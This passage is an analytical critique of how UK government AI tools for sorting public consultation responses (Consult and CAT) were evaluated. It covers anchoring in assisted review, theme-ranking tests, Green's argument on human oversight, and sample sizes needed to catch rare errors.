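In its October 2025 response to the Pathways to Work consultation, the UK government said it considers an AI tool good if reviewers agree with the tool at least as often as they agree with one another. Consult therefore had to match the human score of 0.71, and it scored higher. The government had made a stronger claim after the water trial, when it called Consult "at least as accurate and reliable as humans".

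This reasoning would be fairly strong if two people and the model had each coded the same answers separately. But the reviewers started from Consult's ticks, which favours Consult even if every reviewer is diligent. Suppose Consult gives an answer theme A. One reviewer keeps A and adds B, and the other keeps A and adds C. Each reviewer's coding then has an F1 score of 0.67 against Consult's, but the two reviewers score only 0.5 against each other. Consult agrees with each reviewer more than they agree with each other, even though both thought it had missed a theme.

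Because the reviewers edited Consult's output, one set of edits separates Consult from each reviewer, while two sets separate the reviewers from each other. Consult can agree with the reviewers less than they agree with each other only if they often make the same edits, as they would if it made frequent and obvious mistakes. The trials are therefore good evidence that Consult is not often plainly wrong, but they can't show how it compares with people who start from a blank form. The Department for Transport tested CAT both ways, on different sets of questions. CAT scored 0.75 in blind review and 0.93 when reviewers amended its output.

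According to the UK government, Consult agreed with "one or both" of the human groups in the water trial almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. Consult had two chances to match, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The comparable figures are on *Insights*, a web page that lists the Incubator for AI's evaluations. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 64% to 69% of responses, which is still better than 55%, but by much less.

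These figures also let us estimate how often both groups made the same correction to Consult's themes. Consult matched one group on 64% of responses, the other on 69%, and at least one of them on 83%, so it matched both on about 50%. The groups agreed with each other on 55%, so on about 5% of responses they both rejected Consult's themes and chose the same replacement. The estimate is rough because the percentages are rounded. Since two people separately made the same correction to each of these responses, they are the trial's best evidence of real mistakes, and an auditor should read them first.

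In Pathways to Work, the 0.816 and the 0.710 are also hard to compare because they come from different phases and describe different answers. The theme list may have improved between the phases, and a clearer list helps everyone to agree. Two people coding the later answers might have scored 0.75 or 0.85 against each other, but nobody measured this. In the double review, Consult and two reviewers worked on the same 17,000 answers, which would have allowed a direct comparison, but the Incubator for AI's summary tables include no score for Consult from that phase. The very narrow confidence interval around the 0.816 (0.813 to 0.818) allows for chance in the choice of answers, but not for a change in the theme list.

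Using human disagreement as a pass mark is also odd, because the test gets easier as people disagree more. The human scores so far were 0.81, 0.74 and 0.71, and Consult's result on Pathways to Work would have tied with the first. If a theme list were so vague that two people scored 0.4, a model could pass with 0.4, when the right response would be to rewrite the list.

### Theme rankings and the 5% cut-off

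The Incubator for AI argues that knowing which themes are most common matters more to policymakers than exact counts. It therefore ranked the themes for each question by frequency, once using Consult's mapping and once using the reviewers' corrections, and measured how far each theme moved between the two rankings.

In Pathways to Work, themes moved half a place in the ranking on average after human review, and three places at most. Four of the 140 themes moved more than two places, and in five of the 17 questions no theme moved. This is reassuring for an official who wants to know the main objections to a proposal, although the reviewers started from the themes Consult had assigned.

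But a ranking of themes can stay the same even when the model misses many of the responses that belong to them. The Incubator for AI's Scottish evaluation gives enough detail to show this for one question. The table below covers six of that question's ten themes, which the evaluation identifies only by letter. The sixth column gives the recall for each theme, which is the share of the responses assigned to it in the reviewers' corrected coding that the model also assigned to it.

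| Theme | Consult's count | Removed by reviewers | Added by reviewers | Corrected count | Share that Consult had found | Rank before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 318 | 84 | 16 | 250 | 94% | 1st, 2nd |
| B | 277 | 18 | 70 | 329 | 79% | 2nd, 1st |
| C | 109 | 2 | 35 | 142 | 75% | 3rd, 3rd |
| F | 53 | 11 | 29 | 71 | 59% | 6th, 5th |
| G | 41 | 5 | 21 | 57 | 63% | 7th, 7th |
| J | 6 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50% | 10th, 10th |

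The Incubator for AI chose this question as its illustration, noting that no theme moved more than one place and writing that the top three themes remained unchanged. The top three did contain the same themes, but theme A lost first place because reviewers removed it from more than a quarter of the responses to which Consult had assigned it.

Theme J came last in both rankings, so the ranking test shows no change, even though Consult found only half of the ten responses that the reviewers put under that theme. Ten is a very small number, and the reviewers may have been wrong about some of them. But themes C and G also kept their places, and Consult missed a quarter of the responses for C and over a third for G. If a model missed a fifth of the mentions of every theme, all the counts would be too low but the ranking would stay the same.

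Consult seems to undercount. In the single review for Pathways to Work, reviewers added 19,047 mappings and removed 6,498, a net increase of 12,549. The Incubator for AI suggests that reviewers were more inclined than Consult to include a theme, but the published totals could also mean that Consult overlooked points that people made. Either way, the counts for answers that nobody reviewed are probably lower than careful readers would have produced.

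The Pathways test also left out themes with fewer than 5% of the responses. For a question with 5,000 answers in the sample, that means any theme with fewer than 250. Even if Consult had lost all of those themes, the average change in rank would still have been half a place.

The Scottish test had no such cut-off. Its 87 themes moved by about 0.9 of a place on average, and by as many as five. The smaller movement in Pathways to Work may reflect a better tool, but it may also reflect the removal of the themes most likely to move.

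The evaluation also doesn't specify whose count was used to apply the 5% cut-off. If it was Consult's, the cut-off could hide errors that the test should find. For example, if reviewers found a theme in 8% of answers but Consult found it in only 4%, the theme would be excluded from the test because Consult had missed half of the answers that contained it.

Themes too uncommon to be listed separately add up to a lot of text. One UK government consultation question asked how the government should run Access to Work, a scheme that pays for workplace support for disabled people. The published table for this question lists the ten most common themes, three of which each have between 4.0% and 4.4% of the responses. The biggest entry is "Other", with 3,612 of 5,663 responses (64%), compared with 1,098 for the biggest named theme. "Other" presumably combines the less common themes with points that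 fitted no theme.

When officials edited the theme lists, they sometimes kept a less common theme from Consult's long list because they thought it particularly important. The theme was then included in the count, but the ranking test provides no evidence that Consult mapped responses to it correctly.

### Answers that fitted no theme

Reviewers in Pathways to Work could also tick "None of the above" when an answer made a substantive point that was missing from the list of themes. They did so for about 3,200 (4.5%) of the 70,738 answers in the single review. The Incubator for AI took this low rate as a sign that the list was complete enough and had missed no common theme.

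This conclusion is fair for common themes. There were about 187 such answers per question on average, so even if they had all made the same point, it would usually have fallen just short of the 5% line. But the percentage doesn't show what the 3,200 answers said. They might be 3,200 unrelated remarks, or forty separate warnings, each made by eighty people. Reading them all at one a minute would take about 53 hours, or less than half an hour for each of the 125 reviewers. Since the reviewers had already picked out these answers, reading them would have been a quick way to look for missing themes.

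The true share of answers with a missing point may well be higher than 4.5%. A reviewer who finds a listed theme and an unlisted point in the same answer may tick only the theme, because "None of the above" sounds wrong when a listed theme applies. In Scotland the equivalent label was "Other", and reviewers added it to 14% of responses.

Not all of those additions meant the list was incomplete. The Scottish reviewers told the Incubator for AI that they sometimes used "Other" for a generally negative comment, or because they had overlooked an existing theme. When they returned to the responses, they often found that the missing point had been on Consult's original long list but was lost when the software condensed the list or officials edited it. The reviewers concluded that they should have trusted the original themes more. Another lesson is to keep the long list and compare it with the "Other"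 responses before finalising the counts.

Consult was poor at detecting missing themes. In the Scottish trial, it used the label "Other" only 47 times, compared with 793 times in the reviewers' corrected coding. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's incorrect label "No reason given".

By the time of the Pathways trial, only the reviewers could choose these two labels. When Consult left an answer without a theme, its mapping did not show whether the answer was an empty remark or made a point missing from the list. People had to read the answers to produce the 4.5% figure.

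### The campaign answers

An annex to the Pathways evaluation covers answers submitted through a campaign website. One of the website's questions was how losing Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, would affect the respondent's life. Reviewers checked Consult's mapping of three free-text questions in the same two phases as before, with 1,000 answers per question in the double review and 500 in the single review.

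In the double review, Consult scored about 0.46 against one reviewer and 0.42 against the other, while the reviewers scored about 0.48 against each other. These scores are directly comparable because they cover the same answers. Consult scored slightly lower, although some of the confidence intervals overlap and there may be no real difference. In the single review, Consult's score rose to about 0.86. The Incubator for AI concluded that Consult's performance "matches, and potentially surpasses" the usual agreement between people.

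That conclusion compares Consult's score in the later single review with the reviewers' score in the earlier double review, which is the wrong human baseline. Consult's own score almost doubled between the two reviews, so something important had changed, and it almost certainly would have raised the human score too. If a second reviewer had also scored 0.86 against Consult on the later answers, both reviewers' codings would have been close to Consult's, and therefore fairly close to each other. They could hardly have scored as low as 0.48.

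The annex doesn't explain the jump. The most likely cause is a revised theme list. Reviewers who score 0.48 against each other after starting from the same ticks are probably struggling with unclear or overlapping themes, and in the main consultation experts gave feedback on the themes between the phases. Engineers may also have changed the model's instructions or fixed a fault, or the later answers may have been shorter or simpler. The later reviewers may have been different people, or more willing to accept the ticks they were shown. In the double review, a score near 0.44 means that reviewers changed many of the ticks, so they were clearly not accepting them by default.

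If a better theme list raised the score, the campaign result is a success for the process, and departments should test their lists on a small sample before mapping everything. If the reviewers became less critical, the 0.86 is very weak evidence of accuracy. The theme lists from both phases and the number of edits per answer would help a lot in determining which explanation is right, as would a second reader for 200 of the later answers.

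Many of the disagreements behind the low scores in the double review are probably subtle, with no clear mistake on either side. When people describe how they would manage without a benefit, they write about rent, medication, fear, and a daughter who would have to give up work, and careful readers will divide such an account into themes in different ways. The UK government's response summarised the surveys that outside organisations had run as a list of key themes without counts. Readers can't tell how common each point was, but the list doesn't present uncertain counts as precise.

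### Comparison with the old method

Consult's makers can fairly reply that human reviewers don't read every response perfectly either. Two reviewers of the same Pathways answer chose different themes 35% of the time, even though they started with the same themes ticked. The Department for Transport similarly says of its own tool that a perfect score against human coding is often unattainable, because experts legitimately disagree and coders make mistakes.

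Human analysts of very large consultations also sometimes read and coded only a sample of the responses. If 40 of 40,000 people raise a particular danger, analysts who carefully code a tenth of the responses by hand will see it about four times. A model that reads every response but recognises the danger only half the time will find it about twenty times. The model is clearly better for discovering that anyone raised the danger, provided that the danger is on the theme list.

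Another advantage of Consult is that it draws up that list from all the available responses, while analysts often work from the first one or two hundred. Some of the Scottish reviewers also thought the software kept them from projecting their own preconceptions onto the responses.

These are good reasons to use such a tool, but they don't show that its errors are like human errors, even where the average scores are equal. If 125 people share the coding and one misunderstands a theme, the mistake affects less than 1% of the answers, and other people's mistakes will partly offset it. If a model applies the wrong definition of a theme, it does so for every answer, so its mistakes all push the count in one direction, even though its F1 score may be no worse than a person's.

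Sampling errors are also easier to describe honestly. Analysts who code a tenth of the responses know that they have not seen the rest, and they can calculate how uncertain their totals are. A department that has run every response through a model may believe that it has missed nothing. In a small exercise, staff are likely to find what the model missed, because they still read the responses. *Insights* reports that when the government analysed 800 responses about digital inclusion, writing the full report still required reading all of them, but nobody does that with 50,000.

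## What reviewers catch when they see the model's answer first

Reviewing a model's themes is a different task from writing them, and it can expose even a conscientious official to two biases. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a starting value, and automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion too readily.

### How a ticked box steers the reader

The response about parking permits reads, "Fine by me, so long as there's still a person on the phone." A blind reader sees it beside a list of empty boxes and has to work out what the writer wants. An assisted reviewer sees "supports online renewal" already ticked and only has to decide whether the tick is wrong. On a blank form she might have concluded that the writer opposes the plan, but "fine by me" seems to justify the tick, so she has no strong reason to change it and leaves it alone.

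Whether a reviewer notices the missing condition depends partly on what the screen shows. If the list of themes includes "keep the telephone service", the empty box beside it reminds her to check. If it doesn't, she has to think of the condition herself and then choose "None of the above". After fifty correct ticks, she will probably check the next one less carefully. If the tool also gives a reason for its choice, she sees only the argument in favour of the tick.

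Reviewers do add themes that the model missed, as well as removing ones they think are wrong. In the Scottish trial they added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times, according to the Incubator for AI, and in Pathways to Work additions outnumbered removals by almost three to one. But these figures count only the omissions that reviewers noticed, and there may be few removals because people hesitate to overrule the model.

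### CAT in blind and assisted review

The Department for Transport tested CAT both with and without showing people its themes first, and published the results in December 2025. In the blind test of theme generation, people drew up themes for 11 questions without seeing CAT's list. CAT found 124 of their 165 themes, or 75%. In the live pilots, officials edited CAT's list, which originally contained 90% of the 480 main themes they ended up with.

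The blind test of theme mapping compared CAT with people who had independently coded about 9,100 responses using the same human-written themes. In the assisted test, social researchers corrected CAT's mapping of 720 responses.

| Measure | Blind | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Human themes that CAT found | 75% | 90% |
| CAT's themes that had a human match | 50% | 91% |
| Mapping: precision | 0.71 | 0.96 |
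| Mapping: recall | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Mapping: F1 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Mapping: kappa | 0.71 | 0.91 |

Most of the rise in the mapping score comes from precision. The blind coders had not chosen 29% of the themes that CAT assigned, while the assisted reviewers removed only 4%. Anchoring would produce this pattern, because reviewers would keep themes that they would not have chosen themselves. But blind coders also overlook things, and seeing CAT's themes may draw reviewers' attention to points that are really there. For eight of the 11 questions, the department counted a theme as correct only if at least two of three coders had chosen it, so a theme that CAT assigned correctly counted as a mistake if only one coder had noticed it. Seeing the model's answer may have made the assisted reviewers more accurate, more inclined to agree with it, or both.

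The two tests also used different questions and people. Paid online workers wrote the answers to those same eight blind questions and did most of the coding, whereas the live pilots used real submissions and professional researchers. The other three blind questions came from a real call for ideas on transport strategy. CAT's mapping averaged 0.82 on those three, and counting only them narrows the gap with the assisted score from 0.18 to 0.11.

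That call for ideas appears in both tests of theme generation, so it gives the closest comparison in the evaluation. CAT found about 75% of the human themes in the blind test of three questions and 84% in the assisted test of 19 questions. The share of CAT's own themes that had a human match rose much more, from about 60% to 89%. The scoring rules still differed. In the blind test, a language model judged whether two themes made the same point, while in the assisted test, a theme counted as wrong even if only its title had been changed. This stricter rule lowers the assisted scores, so it can't explain why they are higher.

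A more serious problem is that the assisted test uses the officials' edited list as the answer key. If both CAT and the officials miss a theme, it is absent from the key and CAT loses no marks. The department writes that human review brings the probability of finding every main theme close to 100%. The 90% figure can't support that claim, because it doesn't measure what the reviewers overlooked.

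The number of themes officials added varied between pilots. In a survey of residents of Kharkiv, in Ukraine, they added three themes to CAT's ten, so reviewers can notice gaps. In a consultation on booking driving tests, which drew about 25,600 responses per question, they added no main theme to any of the six questions. CAT was using newer models by then and may have found every main theme, or the reviewers may not have looked far beyond its list. A small call for evidence on ports slightly supports the first explanation. The team read all of the roughly 34 answers to each question and added no main theme, although they too had CAT's list in front of them.

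A detail in the evaluation's annex suggests that people also anchor on one another's work. Two researchers separately coded 50 responses to one question and reached a kappa of 0.77. For two other questions, each researcher coded one set of responses and the other reviewed a tenth of it, or about 20 responses. Their agreement score rose to 0.99. The samples are tiny and those two questions may have been easier, but the increase resembles the one between blind and assisted review, even though no model was involved.

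The question that the researchers coded separately is also the only one in the evaluation where CAT and two professionals all worked blind. CAT's kappa with the researchers was 0.60, well below the 0.77 between the researchers. On the eight questions that paid workers coded, CAT agreed with the workers slightly more than they agreed with each other. On the Kharkiv survey, which social researchers coded, CAT's kappa was 0.92, compared with 0.75 between the researchers, but CAT's figure comes from assisted review. The department concludes that CAT performs comparably to human experts overall, but most of the people in this comparison were not experts, and CAT did worse on the one question that professionals coded blind.

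Assisted review also weakens tests for bias. In Pathways to Work, reviewers changed Consult's themes for 27.0% of answers from people who reported a disability or health condition and 27.6% of answers from those who did not. The Incubator for AI took this as a sign that the tool treats both groups alike. That may be right, but the rates could also be similar if Consult misread disabled people's answers in a way that reviewers tended to accept. The Department for Transport's study is a stronger test for bias because the coding was blind. It found no consistent difference in CAT's accuracy by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender or first language across 3,612 responses. However, its participants came from an online research panel, and only 11 were 70 or older.

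### Experiments that vary what the reader sees

Researchers can measure anchoring directly by giving the same texts to randomly chosen groups and showing the model's answer to only some of the groups. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, a 2025 paper by Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara, reports an experiment of this kind, in which 410 people made more than 7,000 judgements on texts with several plausible labels. The model's suggestions made people more confident but no faster. People adopted the suggestions often enough to change the overall distribution of labels. The model also scored significantly higher when graded against these labels than against labels people had chosen unaided.

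CAT's 0.93 and Consult's published scores come from the same kind of grading. Policy officials know their subject and may resist suggestions better than online workers do, so the effect could be smaller for them, but it probably still exists.

In *Bias in the Loop*, another experiment from 2025, Jacob Beck, Stephanie Eckman, Christoph Kern and Frauke Kreuter studied how 2,784 participants checked an AI system's suggestions. Requiring some participants to correct the errors they flagged made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Participants who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than those who liked it. On Consult's review screen, a reviewer who spots an error also has to choose the right themes. Reviewers might catch more errors if they could click a "looks wrong" button and leave the correction to a colleague. Including some sceptics would also help, since the reviewers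 are otherwise likely to come from the team that wanted the tool.

Both experiments used short items that a person could check one at a time. An official checking a written summary of a thousand submissions cannot remember them all, so omissions are probably harder to notice in a summary than in theme mapping.

### Review times

The median review in Pathways to Work took 19 seconds, and 78% of reviews took less than a minute. In Scotland the median was 23 seconds. These quick reviews weren't necessarily careless, because most answers were short. Answers that Pathways reviewers finished in 10 to 20 seconds averaged 33 words, which most adults can read in about eight seconds. That leaves a few seconds to check the list of themes. Reviewers can reject an obviously wrong theme in that time, but they probably can't consider whether a polite sentence is sarcastic.

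| Review time in seconds | Scotland: average words | Scotland: average changes | Pathways: average words | Pathways: average changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 12 | 0.07 | 14 | 0.40 |
| 10–20 | 35 | 0.49 | 33 | 0.53 |
| 30–40 | 68 | 0.95 | 52 | 0.69 |
| Over 60 | 138 | 1.10 | 70 | 0.72 |

The Incubator for AI points out that reviewers spent longer on long answers and on answers where they made more changes, and concludes that they took the time they needed. The link with length is reassuring, but the link with changes is weaker evidence because making changes itself takes time. A reviewer who reads a difficult answer too quickly and misses a problem will record a short time and no changes, just like one who correctly approves an easy answer.

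The UK government announced that experts "only needed 22 hours to check the results" after an AI tool sorted more than 50,000 responses to the water review. That would be 1.6 seconds per response if they had reread everything, but the Independent Water Commission explains that its evaluation compared the tool with human reviewers on a sample. Policy experts also read the long submissions individually, and the Commission considered two of the campaigns separately because their responses, 4,146 in total, did not fit the questionnaire.

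Neither the announcement nor the Commission's summary gives the size of the sample. At the median speed of the Pathways reviewers, 22 hours would cover about 4,200 answers, or 2,100 if two people read each one. That would be a respectable sample for estimating how often reviewers change the tool's themes, but a reader who sees "check the results" next to "50,000 responses" will probably assume that far more were checked.

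Official promises about Consult can be misunderstood in the same way. When DSIT announced the Scottish trial, it said officials would "always review the themes and how responses are sorted into them" through a dashboard with filters and a search function. An official could keep this promise by looking over the totals and opening a few responses.

### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

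Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe it and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the checking the policies expect. The requirement then gives false reassurance. An agency can adopt a faulty tool because a person will supervise it, and when the tool fails, the blame can fall on that person instead of the agency or the supplier.

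Green would require an agency to show beforehand that an algorithm suits the task and that the planned oversight works in practice. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

His concern about reassurance applies to public consultations. The Department for Transport's earlier research on public attitudes found that people were generally satisfied with the planned level of human oversight because officials would still write the final response. The department now describes CAT as having "robust human oversight". If people accept the tool on that basis, the department needs to know what its reviewers would miss.

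Much of the evidence behind Green's first point concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, where a judge can't look up the right answer. It may apply less to Consult and CAT, because someone who reviews a theme has the original response on the screen. That should help reviewers catch plain misreadings. It helps less with the remark about the bus passes, where the original text doesn't settle the matter, and it doesn't help with responses that nobody opens.

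Another reply is that imperfect review is better than none. Pathways reviewers made more than 25,000 changes to Consult's themes in the single review alone, and many of those presumably improved the data. Green can accept this, because his argument is about how much confidence the review justifies. The published evaluations of both tools only score the model against its reviewers. Without a test of the reviewers on a set of known errors, they don't provide the evidence he demands that the oversight works.

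The Scottish reviewers wanted to check only a share of responses in future, but said they first needed more confidence in the mapping. If that confidence comes from assisted reviews, and seeing the model's ticks makes reviewers more likely to agree with them, officials may reduce the checking because of inflated agreement scores.

### Better designs and what they cost

The simplest improvement is to have two people code a random subsample before either sees the model's output. The Department for Transport estimates that CAT saved about 15,000 hours and £0.5 million on 200,000 responses compared with rigorous manual analysis, which is about 4.5 minutes per response and £33 an hour. At those rates, two people who each code 200 answers to one question would need about 30 hours in total, costing roughly £1,000.

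The department estimates that a medium-sized consultation costs £80,000 to £100,000, and CAT is supposed to save 50% to 70% of that. Spending £1,000 on one important question would use a small part of the saving. Doing the same for all 17 Pathways questions would cost about £17,000, so a department with a long questionnaire would have to choose which questions matter most or use smaller samples.

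With blind coding, however, people overlook points that a model would have shown them. The software could hide the model's themes until the reviewer has saved her own, then display both for her to reconcile. If it keeps both her first and final answers, an auditor can see where she corrected an oversight and where she deferred to the model. This takes longer than assisted review, and a hurried reviewer may still defer at the second stage.

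The Incubator for AI could have measured anchoring during the Pathways double review, when two people checked each of 17,000 answers. If the software had hidden Consult's ticks from one randomly chosen member of each pair, the difference between the two groups would have shown how much the ticks influenced the reviewers. Doing this for a tenth of the answers would have taken roughly 130 hours at the department's manual rate, or about an hour for each of the 125 reviewers.

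The list of themes needs an independent check too, because blind coders who use the model's list cannot assign a theme that it lacks. Officials working on the consultation "A railway fit for Britain's future" found their themes by hand first and then used CAT's list as a cross-check. This order protects them from anchoring, but they lose most of the time saved if they analyse everything by hand. It would be quicker for one person to read 100 or 200 responses and write a list before opening the model's.

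Managers can also reward reviewers for finding errors. At present a reviewer who approves everything finishes sooner and causes no trouble. A bonus for each change would encourage pointless edits, so a second reader who doesn't know who proposed the change should confirm it before it earns a bonus. Even then, reviewers will tend to look for errors that are easy to prove, because they get nothing for flagging a dropped condition or an ambiguous joke if the second reader disagrees. A department could list those disagreements separately.

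Sending reviewers only the model's low-confidence assignments would reduce their work further. The Department for Transport tried to identify these from the probabilities that the models attach to their output, but the probabilities were close to 100% for every assignment tested, including those that human reviewers considered wrong.

### CAT's optional review of mapping

The Department for Transport justifies making the review of mapping optional by pointing to its strong mapping results. It also argues that consultation analysis is valuable mainly for its depth and context, and that officials should treat the counts as estimates.

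The evidence on anchoring partly supports this choice. If assisted reviewers leave 96% of the ticks in place whether or not they would have made them, a department loses little by skipping that review. The hours would be better spent on the list of themes, because omitting a theme affects every response that raises it, while a mapping error may affect only one.

But the same evidence undermines the department's confidence in the mapping. The 0.93 comes from assisted review, and for the driving-test consultation it rests on one social researcher's check of 100 responses per question, or about 0.4% of them. In the blind test, scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.90 depending on the question, so a good average is a poor predictor of how CAT will do on the next consultation. The department also found that small changes in the instructions affected the results, and that it had to rewrite and retest them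 whenever it changed models. An evaluation of version 1.0 may not hold for the version a team uses a year later.

Officials still read responses to choose quotations for the report, but they usually look for them under a theme. They may notice a response that doesn't belong there, but they won't see the ones that CAT failed to put there. A small blind sample for each important question would be a better requirement than the assisted review, which is now optional. If the sample gives a score nearer 0.62 than 0.90, the team can rewrite the theme descriptions and run the mapping again before anyone relies on the counts.

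## How many responses must be read to find a rare error

Even a careful reviewer can catch an error only if her sample includes the affected response. When the Department for Transport tested CAT's theme mapping on its driving-test consultation, a researcher checked 100 of the roughly 25,600 responses to each question. If CAT had made a serious mistake on one in every 1,000 responses, it would have misrepresented about 26 people per question, and a sample of 100 would have missed all of them nine times out of ten.

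### The chance of seeing at least one error

Suppose that a model makes a certain kind of error in a share p of all responses, and a reviewer reads n responses chosen at random. Each response has a probability of 1 − p of being free of the error. The probability that all n are free of it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the error affects 1 in 1,000 responses, a sample of 200 has an 18% chance of containing at least one error, and a sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance. For a 95% chance, the probability that a sample of n responses contains no errors, 0.999^n, must fall to 0.05, so n = log(0.05) / log(0.999), or 2,995 responses. Reading them would take about 16 hours at 19 seconds each, the median review time in Pathways to Work.

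This calculation assumes that reviewers notice every error they read. If they notice only half, they will find an error in only 1 in 2,000 responses on average, and they need to read about 5,990 responses. A department could measure the share its reviewers notice by planting known errors.

| Share of responses with the error | Readings for a 95% chance, if reviewers notice every error | Hours at 19 seconds each | Readings if they notice half |
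|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 0.3 | 119 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1.6 | 598 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 16 | 5,990 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 158 | 59,914 |

The table is for very large consultations. In smaller ones the numbers are somewhat lower, because each response a reviewer reads leaves fewer that could contain the error, but they can still be large. In the consultation on parking permits, the hospice nurse and two others warned that patients would die before the identity check was complete. A sample of 1,000 from the 40,000 responses has a 7% chance of including at least one of their three responses. For a 95% chance, reviewers would have to read about 25,300.

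Seeing one error may not be enough either, because a reviewer who finds a single odd mistake will probably correct it and move on. If she needs to see three examples before she suspects a pattern, and the error affects 1 in 1,000 responses, she has to read about 6,300 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing three.

### What a clean sample rules out

The same formula shows how much a department can conclude when reviewers find no serious errors. If they read 1,000 responses and find none, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, because at that rate a sample of 1,000 would contain no serious errors about 5% of the time. In a consultation with 50,000 responses, 0.3% is 150 responses.

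Doctors use a shortcut for this calculation called the "rule of three", which the statistician Hanley published in 1983. If none of n patients suffered a complication, we can be 95% confident that the risk is at most 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The medical article *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* urges surgeons to learn the rule.

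The rule assumes that whoever is looking will notice the complication when it occurs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to collecting evidence on the harms of treatments, advises readers of a "no adverse effects" claim to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for such effects, as well as how many patients they studied. If consultation reviewers notice only half of the serious errors, finding none in a sample of 1,000 still allows a serious error rate of up to 0.6%, or 300 responses in 50,000.

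A "clean" sample has to mean one without serious errors, because reviewers will disagree with some of the themes in any sample from a real consultation. In Pathways to Work, they changed the themes on about 27% of answers. Someone therefore has to define a serious error before the reading starts. Otherwise, a team that wants to pass the test can dismiss each mistake it finds as a matter of interpretation.

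The 150 is an upper limit, not the most likely number. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback criticise relying on such limits out of caution, because the results can mislead later decisions. They prefer to combine the clean sample with whatever else is known. For example, if reviewers had found 3 serious errors in 2,000 responses to similar consultations, adding 1,000 clean responses would give 3 in 3,000, or about 50 in a consultation of 50,000. That figure is more useful for planning than 0 or 150. But it assumes the earlier consultations are similar, and a department that has since changed its model or instructions can't be sure that they are.

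### How CAT's users decide how much to read

The Department for Transport had to tell officials how many responses to read before they signed off CAT's list of themes. An annex to its evaluation describes a calculator for this purpose. The team simulated 200,000 consultations with different numbers of responses and themes, simulated a human review of each, and recorded whether the reviewers' sample contained the themes. It then fitted a statistical model that uses the features of a consultation to predict the chance that a sample will contain its themes.

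In the department's example, a question has 5,000 responses and 15 main themes. Each theme occurs in at least 5% of responses, and no response contains more than five themes. The calculator's recommended sample is 120 responses, which gives 95% confidence that every theme appears at least once. The simple formula gives a similar answer, about 110, if the themes occur independently and each is in exactly 5% of responses.

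The department notes that the results are sensitive to the 5% minimum, which it took from a suggestion by Savanta, a research company. Under the simple formula, reviewers need to read about 530 of the 5,000 responses if the rarest themes occur in 1% of them, and about 3,400 if they occur in 0.1%, or five responses each. So the recommended sample of 120 is reasonable for points that at least 250 people made, but it offers little protection for points that fewer people made.

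(The simulation counts a review as having "perfect recall" if the sample contains at least 95% of the themes. With 15 themes this does mean all of them, since 14 out of 15 is only 93%. With 40 themes, however, reviewers could miss two and still have perfect recall.)

Officials then adjust the number as they read. If they find themes that CAT missed, they are supposed to continue until new responses stop producing new themes. The department calls this Bayesian updating, the method of revising an estimate as evidence arrives, although the second step relies on the reader's judgement rather than a calculation. The procedure is sensible because it directs more effort to the consultations where CAT did badly. But officials who find nothing new will stop at 120, and by the rule of three, up to 2.5% of the responses (125 people in this example) could still contain an unlisted point.

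Officials can learn little from the procedure about CAT's list of rare themes, the golden insights. In the driving-test consultation, the reviewers' final list averaged 64 golden insights per question, and CAT's recall against it was 1.00, so the reviewers had added virtually none. This is weak evidence that CAT's list was complete, because a sample of 120 from 25,600 responses has only about a 2% chance of containing a point that five people made. Reviewers could judge whether the insights on CAT's list were useful, but they had almost no chance to find missing ones.

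### A single decisive submission

Some submissions matter on their own. Suppose that one engineer among 50,000 respondents has noticed that a safety clause would disable the equipment it is meant to protect. The chance that a random sample includes her response equals the share of responses sampled, so reviewers would have to read 47,500 responses for a 95% chance of reading hers. That would take about 250 hours at 19 seconds each. They would also have to recognise its importance, and an engineer's letter probably takes more than 19 seconds to understand.

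Random sampling is therefore a poor way to look for one particular submission. It's better to start where it is likely to be, such as among responses with attachments, long responses, or responses from people who say they work in the field. Reading a few hundred of these properly would take days, but far less time than reading 47,500.

CAT can help with this search through an optional step that flags unusual responses. Users can ask it to look for concrete proposals, personal experiences, disability perspectives or technical expertise. Using it takes reviewers little time and may well turn up the engineer's response. But if the model doesn't identify her point as technical, her response stays unflagged among tens of thousands of others, and reviewers could find out how often this happens only by sampling the unflagged responses.

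### Subtle errors and ordinary disagreement

Subtle errors can be common, so reviewers will usually have read many of them, but they are hard to distinguish from the changes that reviewers make anyway.

Suppose a department replaces its model and wants to know whether the new one is worse. Reviewers changed the old model's themes on 27% of answers, and the true rate for the new model is 28%. In samples of 1,000 answers per model, reviewers would change the themes on about 270 for the old model and 280 for the new one. But the old model's count would vary by chance between roughly 242 and 298 from sample to sample, so a difference of ten is too small to detect.

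The usual formula for comparing two shares gives the sample size that would make it visible:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.27 × 0.73 + 0.28 × 0.72) / 0.01² ≈ 31,000

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The department needs about 31,000 responses from each model, or 62,000 in total, which would take 330 hours to review. A consultation of 50,000 would not supply enough responses for this test, even though the extra percentage point would affect 500 people.

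Running both models on the same responses reduces the number needed, because the difficulty of the responses then affects both models equally. If the new model did worse on 2% of responses and better on 1%, about 2,400 responses would be enough for the same test.

A more specific question can reduce the work further, but someone has to think of it first. In the parking consultation, 6,000 of the 40,000 respondents supported online renewal on some condition, such as keeping the telephone service, and the model dropped nearly all the conditions. Some reviewers would add the missing condition and others would leave the response alone, so the overall rate of changes might look normal. But if the department asks reviewers only whether a supportive answer contains a condition, a random sample of 200 responses will include about 30 conditional ones. A reviewer who finds that the model dropped the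 condition from 28 of them doesn't need statistics to see the problem.

### Estimating the errors that two reviewers missed

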